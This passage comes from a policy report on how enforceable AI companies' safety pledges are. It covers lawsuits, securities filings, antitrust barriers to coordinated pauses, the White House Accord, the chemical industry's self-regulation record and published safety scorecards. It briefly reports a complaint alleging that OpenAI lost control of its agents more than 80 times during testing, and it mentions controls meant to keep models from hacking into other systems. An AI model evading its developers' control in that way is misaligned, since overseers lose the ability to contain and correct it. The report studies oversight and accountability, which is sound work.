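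All three laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could pass a law that overrides it.

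### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

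Under that chapter, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. Otherwise it has to act, for example by withholding the model or adding safeguards and assessing it again. This is a conditional safety commitment overseen by a regulator. The company still writes the criteria, a weakness shared by the Seoul commitments, but it has to justify them to officials who can demand documents and test the model themselves.

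The fines are also large enough to matter, since a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, but the Commission has been able to impose them for only four months. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, though its power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices is much less clear.

### Suing over a misleading assurance

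On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack, in the main public test of a company's safety assurances in court. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It does not cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law also allows claims based on breaches of other statutes.

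Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

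The older law could cost a company more than SB 53. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

But a lawsuit is slow. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the formal investigation began in August and the subpoena followed at the end of September. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and by then OpenAI had released several more models.

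Deception law also works better against claims of fact than against promises about the future. If a company says "We monitor every test," its logs can be used to prove the claim false. A promise such as "We will pause if a model is too dangerous" is deceptive mainly if the company never meant it or already knew that it could not comply. A company that withdraws such a promise in public, as Anthropic did, gives a prosecutor little basis for a deception case.

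Some plaintiffs have used the companies' own warnings against them. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. If suits like this succeed, companies may become more careful, but their lawyers may also advise them to say less about danger, because plaintiffs can quote their warnings in court.

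### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share sale also obliges it not to mislead investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In a later amendment, quoted in the nonprofits' complaint, it added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

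Anthropic's S-1 filing was more reserved about delaying models than Amodei's essays were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but would carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did. He thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that it described self-improving AI as its core business plan and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it.

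Within five weeks of the filing, Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next pre-training run and paused general releases of new advanced models, without waiting for anyone else. If Mowshowitz read the filing correctly, Anthropic did more on its own than it had led investors to expect. A listed company is safer erring in that direction, because shareholders are more likely to sue over an unexpected loss than over unexpected caution that the market welcomes.

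Securities law is a poor way to enforce a promise to pause. Investors can recover money they lost because of a false statement, but a company that secretly breaks its promise will probably earn more, at least until something goes wrong. In 2022, after two 737 Max planes had crashed, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

The same law can make it easier for a company to keep a pledge. Shareholders would have a weak case against a delay if the company had disclosed in its prospectus that safety might hold products back. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' profits. Its directors may therefore pause for safety, but they are not required to.

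The Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto decisions that rely heavily on the marginal risk argument. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders' special shares and the employees' votes can together overrule the trust, so the veto is weaker than Anthropic's safety policy alone suggests.

### The Charter after OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival that gets close to AGI gained some legal standing in October 2025, but not enough for anyone to enforce it directly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring, obtained 20 concessions for not doing so. One concession required the new for-profit company to adopt the Charter, which contains the promise, as its principles for carrying out its mission, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group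 that had opposed the original plan. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

The group considered the concession important but did not think it made the promise binding. To make it binding, OpenAI would have had to write it into its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates the company, and it did not. OpenAI's duty to the two attorneys general is therefore to keep the Charter in place. They could object if OpenAI dropped the Charter, but they probably could not make it help a particular rival, especially since the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

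The new principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise, which raises the question of whether the company is still honouring this concession. The two attorneys general are best placed to ask OpenAI, because the agreements are with them and they have the right to regular meetings with its executives. Rival labs and private citizens have neither.

Other concessions probably matter more. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders. If the nonprofit's directors neglected these duties for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could intervene. These powers don't depend on whether a rival is "value-aligned" or how close anyone is to AGI. Their main weakness, as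 Not For Private Gain pointed out, is that almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so halting a release would fall to people who had planned it as directors of the company.

### When keeping a promise could be illegal

Antitrust law can prevent labs from carrying out a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into that category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

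A safety motive may not protect a pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause aimed at catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

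The danger depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers then study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It does not settle how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar.

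Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Felstead's analysis implies very different legal risks for them:

| Version | How a pause starts | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Joint agreement | Labs commit in advance to pause if a model fails | High, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output |
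| Shared auditor | Labs sign separate contracts with one auditor, who triggers the pause | Lower, but one lab's failed test still halts its rivals' work |
| Legal duty | A law requires tests and pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Features such as firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The self-ratifying promise has the same problem, because announcements that depend on each other look much more like an agreement than independent ones do.

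A company can face antitrust action for a public offer to its rivals even if none of them accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. On a call with analysts, its chief executive had said that Valassis would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same, and would otherwise return to a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. A pledge to pause AI development if competitors do has the same structure, but its purpose is safety rather than higher prices, so regulators may see it very differently.

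Six days after Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. An agreement may be hard to prove, because the leaders endorsed slowing down without settling on a pace, a date or a way to check on each other. Still, the suit shows that such endorsements carry legal risk, which gives companies a reason to keep future ones vague.

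Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Felstead opposes a general exemption because AI companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and he suggests that they explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits rather than condemn it outright. But such guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

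Congress could give companies more antitrust protection without fully exempting them. A 1984 law already lets companies register joint research ventures. Courts must weigh the benefits of these ventures against their harms, and can award only single damages. Extending that treatment to safety pauses, with a public register and an expiry date, would make an agreement less risky while still allowing courts to punish a cartel. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, but doubts that one is near. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Barmann (2026) noted in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

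Antitrust law is a good reason for a lab not to sign a pact with its rivals, but it does not excuse the lab from pausing alone or explain why it has no published plan for doing so. It also does not prevent a lab from asking the government to require every lab to pause.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, leaders from Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

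The first of its four points calls for strong internal controls during training and release. These should monitor what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems. The second requires each company to give an internal team the authority to check that the controls work. The companies also agreed to bring in outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

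The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these dates breaks no law. It might anger the president, lose government business or strengthen the case for legislation, but those consequences depend on politics at the time. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard.

The Accord could still make other laws more useful. If a company claimed to have empowered a safety team when it had only renamed a committee, Bonta or another attorney general could call the claim deceptive. An auditor's report would supply the kind of evidence that outsiders lacked after the July attack, if the auditor could publish it or show it to a regulator. The Accord's premise that each signatory is responsible for its own technology makes it hard for a company to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse, but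 it doesn't help companies agree on a slower pace together.

### Promises without penalties in other industries

The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 its American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a Canadian programme of safety and environmental principles, and required every member to follow it. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

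King and Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They tracked the toxic emissions that roughly 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by harmfulness and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought that some firms had joined for the reputation and done little.

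Since firms chose whether to join, members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted each firm's membership partly from the characteristics of other firms in its industry, to separate the effect of joining from the firm's reasons for joining. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Their method assumes that those characteristics affected a plant's pollution only through its firm's membership, which is hard to prove. But neither study found the improvement that the programme's supporters had promised.

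In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined when such promises work. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

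Factories are an imperfect comparison, because regulators already had legal limits on pollution and decades of experience in measuring it. AI regulators have neither, so self-regulation may work even less well for AI. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they are easier to watch than thousands of factories.

These studies suggest that regular inspection could do more to hold AI companies to their pledges than a larger fine that authorities rarely impose. SB 53 allows penalties but does not place an inspector inside a company, and embedded evaluators cannot penalise anyone. If California could send its own technical staff to check whether a company was following its published framework, and did the same at rival companies, the company would have less reason to fear that keeping its pledge would put it at a disadvantage.

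## How to assess a pledge from outside

Customers, job applicants and reporters deciding how far to trust a pledge can learn a good deal from public information, even without a regulator's power to demand documents or an embedded evaluator's access to internal records. They can do this by asking separately whether the pledge is likely to change what the company does and whether the company means it.

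A useful first step is to copy the pledge word for word, with its date, because companies edit their pages and people often remember a pledge as stronger than it was. The verb matters most. A company that writes "we may consider delaying" is still free not to delay. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development.

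### Five questions about effect

1. How likely is the trigger, and by when?
2. Who decides whether it has occurred, and what would they lose by saying yes?
3. Who can change the text, and how quickly?
4. What would breaking the promise cost the company, compared with keeping it?
5. What would an outsider see if the company complied, and what would they see if it didn't?

To estimate how likely a trigger is, a reader can split the condition into parts, estimate the probability of each, and check the result against other people's forecasts. While the first version of Anthropic's policy was in force, a prediction market gave a 35% chance that the company's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month. Anthropic never announced such a pause. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the forecast did show that some people thought the commitments might soon constrain the company.

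How the promised step would end also matters. Critics of Anthropic's 2023 policy pointed out that the company could complete its security checklist and carry on, perhaps without ever stopping. Defenders replied that this was intended, because it gave the company a reason to prepare early. Both are right, but a pledge like that is mainly a promise to improve security.

The second question is partly about money, since whoever decides whether the trigger has been met is likely to demand more proof if they would lose money by saying it has. For the third question, the rules on amendments are usually near the end of a framework, and archived copies show how the company has used those rules. The consequences of breaking a promise matter only if the company can't first amend the promise with less harm to itself.

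For the last question, it is best to write down the expected evidence before the trigger occurs. If a company promises to stop training, for example, an outsider might expect postponed releases, idle or reassigned computers, and confirmation from an evaluator. If outsiders would see the same things whether or not the company complied, they cannot hold it to the promise.

Averaging the five answers would be misleading, because one very bad answer is often enough to make a pledge ineffective. A pledge with a likely trigger, an independent judge and a fixed text is still weak if the company can break it without consequences. The same is true of the expected-cost calculation, which multiplies the chances, so one very low chance makes the expected cost low.

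### How much a costly act should change a reader's mind

A reader can judge a company's sincerity by asking what it has spent or given up that an insincere company would not. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are sincere and would keep their word, and the other 100 are insincere and would not. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that it is sincere at 50%.

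Suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 insincere ones, and 90 of the sincere companies and 70 of the insincere ones make a certain pledge. A company that makes the pledge then has only a 56% chance of being sincere, up from 50%. Now suppose 45 of the sincere companies that pledged, and 7 of the insincere ones, also pay for outside verification. A company that does both has an 87% chance of being sincere.

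| What the reader has seen | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Chance that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The pledge | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| The pledge and outside verification | 45 | 7 | 87% |
| The pledge, but no outside verification | 45 | 63 | 42% |

The general rule is

*new odds = old odds × (share of sincere companies that would do this ÷ share of insincere companies that would do this)*

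The pledge multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and the verification by 5. If a company makes the pledge but does not pay for verification, the probability falls to 42%, lower than before the pledge.

Verification is a credible signal because it could expose a company that cheats. The evaluators' fee is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars, whether or not it is sincere, but the risk of exposure is much greater for one that plans to break its word. The test of any sacrifice is therefore whether it would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one, rather than its size.

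The answer depends heavily on the invented percentages. If 30% of the insincere companies would pay for verification instead of 10%, the chance that a company that pays is sincere rises only to 68%. If a government requires verification, nearly every company will pay for it, so paying is no longer a sign of sincerity. The White House Accord has a similar effect, so hiring an auditor to meet the Accord's deadline is weak evidence of a signatory's motives. The auditor could still make the company's pledges more effective by catching breaches.

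Several signs together are also weaker evidence than they seem. A second sign as informative as verification would raise the chance that a company is sincere from 87% to 97%, but only if it were independent of the first. The seven insincere companies that paid for verification may be rich, careful about their image and willing to do anything that looks responsible. If so, they would show the second sign too, and it would add little.

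### Signs to look for before the trigger

A company that expects to keep a promise to pause needs money and a plan for its staff. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training while its partners kept access to the models they already had. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include this promise.

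Suppose a company spends $3 billion a month and earns $2 billion from its existing models. To pause for six months, it needs $6 billion in reserve if its revenue holds up, and $12 billion if its revenue halves because customers leave for newer models. A reader can compare these figures with the company's cash and what it owes for computing power. The company could fake its readiness to pause by calling its ordinary cash a pause fund, or by writing a staffing plan that nobody has tried. Its preparations would be more convincing if the board barred managers from spending the reserve on training, or if the company had rehearsed a pause.

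A second sign that a pledge constrains a company is that the company provides money and access for verification. The best-known case is Anthropic's embedded evaluators, whose access Nolan (2026) described as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. A company can fake this sign by choosing a friendly evaluator, keeping the work narrow or letting the evaluator in too late. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, thought that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of those companies' outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished some tests of a model only after the company had been using it widely for a while.

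Anthropic's rules prohibit some conflicts of interest in outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, after consulting its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When assessing an outside evaluation, it helps to check who chose the evaluator, when its work began and whether it can publish criticism without permission.

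Lobbying helps show whether a company is sincere when the company pays to promote a law that would bind it. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give "substantial financial backing" to its legislative proposal on testing frontier models and to a policy framework on job losses, calling these first steps "to signal our seriousness". An insincere company has less reason to pay for rules it would later want to escape, unless the rules would hurt its rivals more.

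OpenAI has called for institutions that could slow AI development when needed, but its co-founder Greg Brockman was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that set out to discourage AI regulation. The fund started with more than $100 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An executive's donation is not company policy. Still, a company could fake support for regulation by praising a bill in public while its executives or trade associations fight it, or by backing a bill only after having it weakened. The amendments a company asks for are therefore better evidence of its position than its endorsement.

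A company will find it harder to hide breaches of its pledge if employees who report them are protected. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose between at least two recipients, and a board member can receive complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. The company also promises that non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticising it, will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it pays an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

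A company can publish a whistleblowing policy and still punish employees who report problems. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, out of nine companies, had published such a policy. Its reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, most clearly at Meta, which was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The best evidence that a policy works would be a case in which an employee reported a breach, kept their job and saw the company fix the problem. Such cases may stay confidential, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence against a company.

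The last sign to look for is whether a company gives notice before changing its pledge. xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and that the model's cybersecurity test results exceeded the draft thresholds. xAI had not yet adopted those thresholds, so it broke no promise, but a notice period would have given outsiders time to ask why it was removing them. A company can also fake openness by announcing small edits while it quietly reinterprets an important clause or moves the real rule to another document. Readers should therefore compare how the company applies its rules over time, as well as how it words them.

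### Four pledges compared

The table applies both parts of the procedure to four well-known statements. The ratings are judgments based on the public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Question | OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead (Appendix A, first row) | Hassabis's answer at Davos | Second step of Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
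| How likely is the trigger? | Low: a careful rival must be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI | Low: Anthropic needs clear evidence that no rival is close | Very low: all the other big companies must be willing to pause | Moderate for shared safety standards, low for a shared speed limit |
| Who judges? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis, who named nobody else | Undecided |
| How can the text change? | OpenAI can rewrite it, but two attorneys general could object | The Board can change it without advance notice | There is no formal text, and he can change his mind | Amodei can revise his proposal at any time |
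| What would breaking it cost? | Criticism and perhaps legal questions | Criticism and perhaps complaints from investors | Embarrassment | Nothing until companies reach an agreement |
| Could outsiders see compliance? | Partly: they could see help for a rival, but not whether it was due | Partly: evaluators might see a delay, but not how close rivals are | Yes, because advocacy is public | Yes, if every company has evaluators |
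| Likely effect now | Very weak | Weak | Very weak | None as a promise, some as a proposal |
| Evidence of sincerity | Little | Mixed | Little | Fairly strong |

OpenAI's clause would require the largest sacrifice of the four, since the company would have to stop competing. But OpenAI has published no standard for recognising a suitable rival and no plan for assisting one, and it left the promise out of its 2026 principles. This suggests that the current leadership is not preparing to keep the promise, though it doesn't prove that the founders were insincere in 2018.

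Anthropic's promise rates higher on effect because it specifies an action (delaying development and release) and because outside evaluators already work at the company. The evidence that Anthropic is sincere is mixed. It postponed a training run in November 2026 even though this promise did not require it to, which an indifferent company would be less likely to do. But it withdrew a stronger promise in February.

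Hassabis's answer should not count as a company pledge. The Future of Life Institute described him as saying he would support a pause, but he spoke only of advocating one, which he could do by giving a speech. He endorsed pacing again in September, which is mild evidence that he holds the view, but the institute's reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

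Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the second step of Amodei's plan is a request to other companies, not a commitment. Shared safety standards are fairly plausible because the Accord already calls for minimum standards for internal controls. A shared speed limit needs rivals to accept the same number and probably needs legal protection too. Anthropic has made no promise in this step that it could break, but the evidence of its sincerity is strongest here because it carried out the first step and then slowed some of its own work.

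### What published scorecards measure

Readers can start with the work of several groups that have scored the companies systematically. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F, so that governments and researchers could compare frameworks. Later projects produced actual scores.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest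 in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Companies scored poorly on protecting model weights, but the paper gives two different averages, 17% and 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the paper lists with both a zero and full marks.

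The study's highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made audio and images. Many companies passed only because they made no models that generate audio or images, which Wang and colleagues call satisfying an indicator vacuously. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%. A company that pledges to pause under a certain condition also keeps its pledge vacuously if that condition is never met.

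Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They also note that six companies had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

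For the newest Future of Life Institute index, published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28, which the institute calls a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

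Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That could make the grades harsher, but anyone can check the changes to the pause promises by comparing the old and new texts. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards.

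| Company | Public evidence of keeping White House commitments, end of 2024 | Quality of framework text, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

The same company can score very well or poorly depending on the criteria. The White House study credited any sufficient public evidence that a company had acted, while SaferAI required the detail expected of a nuclear plant. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework but much lower in the index, which also covers research, incidents and treatment of staff.

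All three scorecards can assess whether a company has published something and whether it has a process, but not how it would act on a promise whose trigger has never occurred, because there is no behaviour to score. SaferAI's graders say they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether the company will follow it. They gave their top mark to a version of Anthropic's policy that contained the promise to pause, and Anthropic withdrew that promise the following February.

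An overall grade can also hide such a withdrawal. Anthropic kept its C+ from the institute's previous index in July, although the reviewers strongly criticised it for dropping the promise. Each of the six areas counts for a sixth of the overall score, so even if the reviewers had taken a full point off Anthropic's safety framework score for the withdrawal, its total would have fallen by only 0.17. Readers mainly interested in pause promises will learn more from the reviewers' comments than from the grade.

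A good record on easy promises is only weak evidence that a company will keep hard ones. Suppose sincere companies keep 95% of their easy promises and insincere ones keep 90%, because breaking them isn't worth the trouble. A reader who starts from even odds and sees a company keep ten easy promises should raise the chance that it is sincere to about 63%. Suppose instead that the reader sees the company keep a single very hard promise, which 60% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would keep. That should raise the chance from even odds to about 86%.
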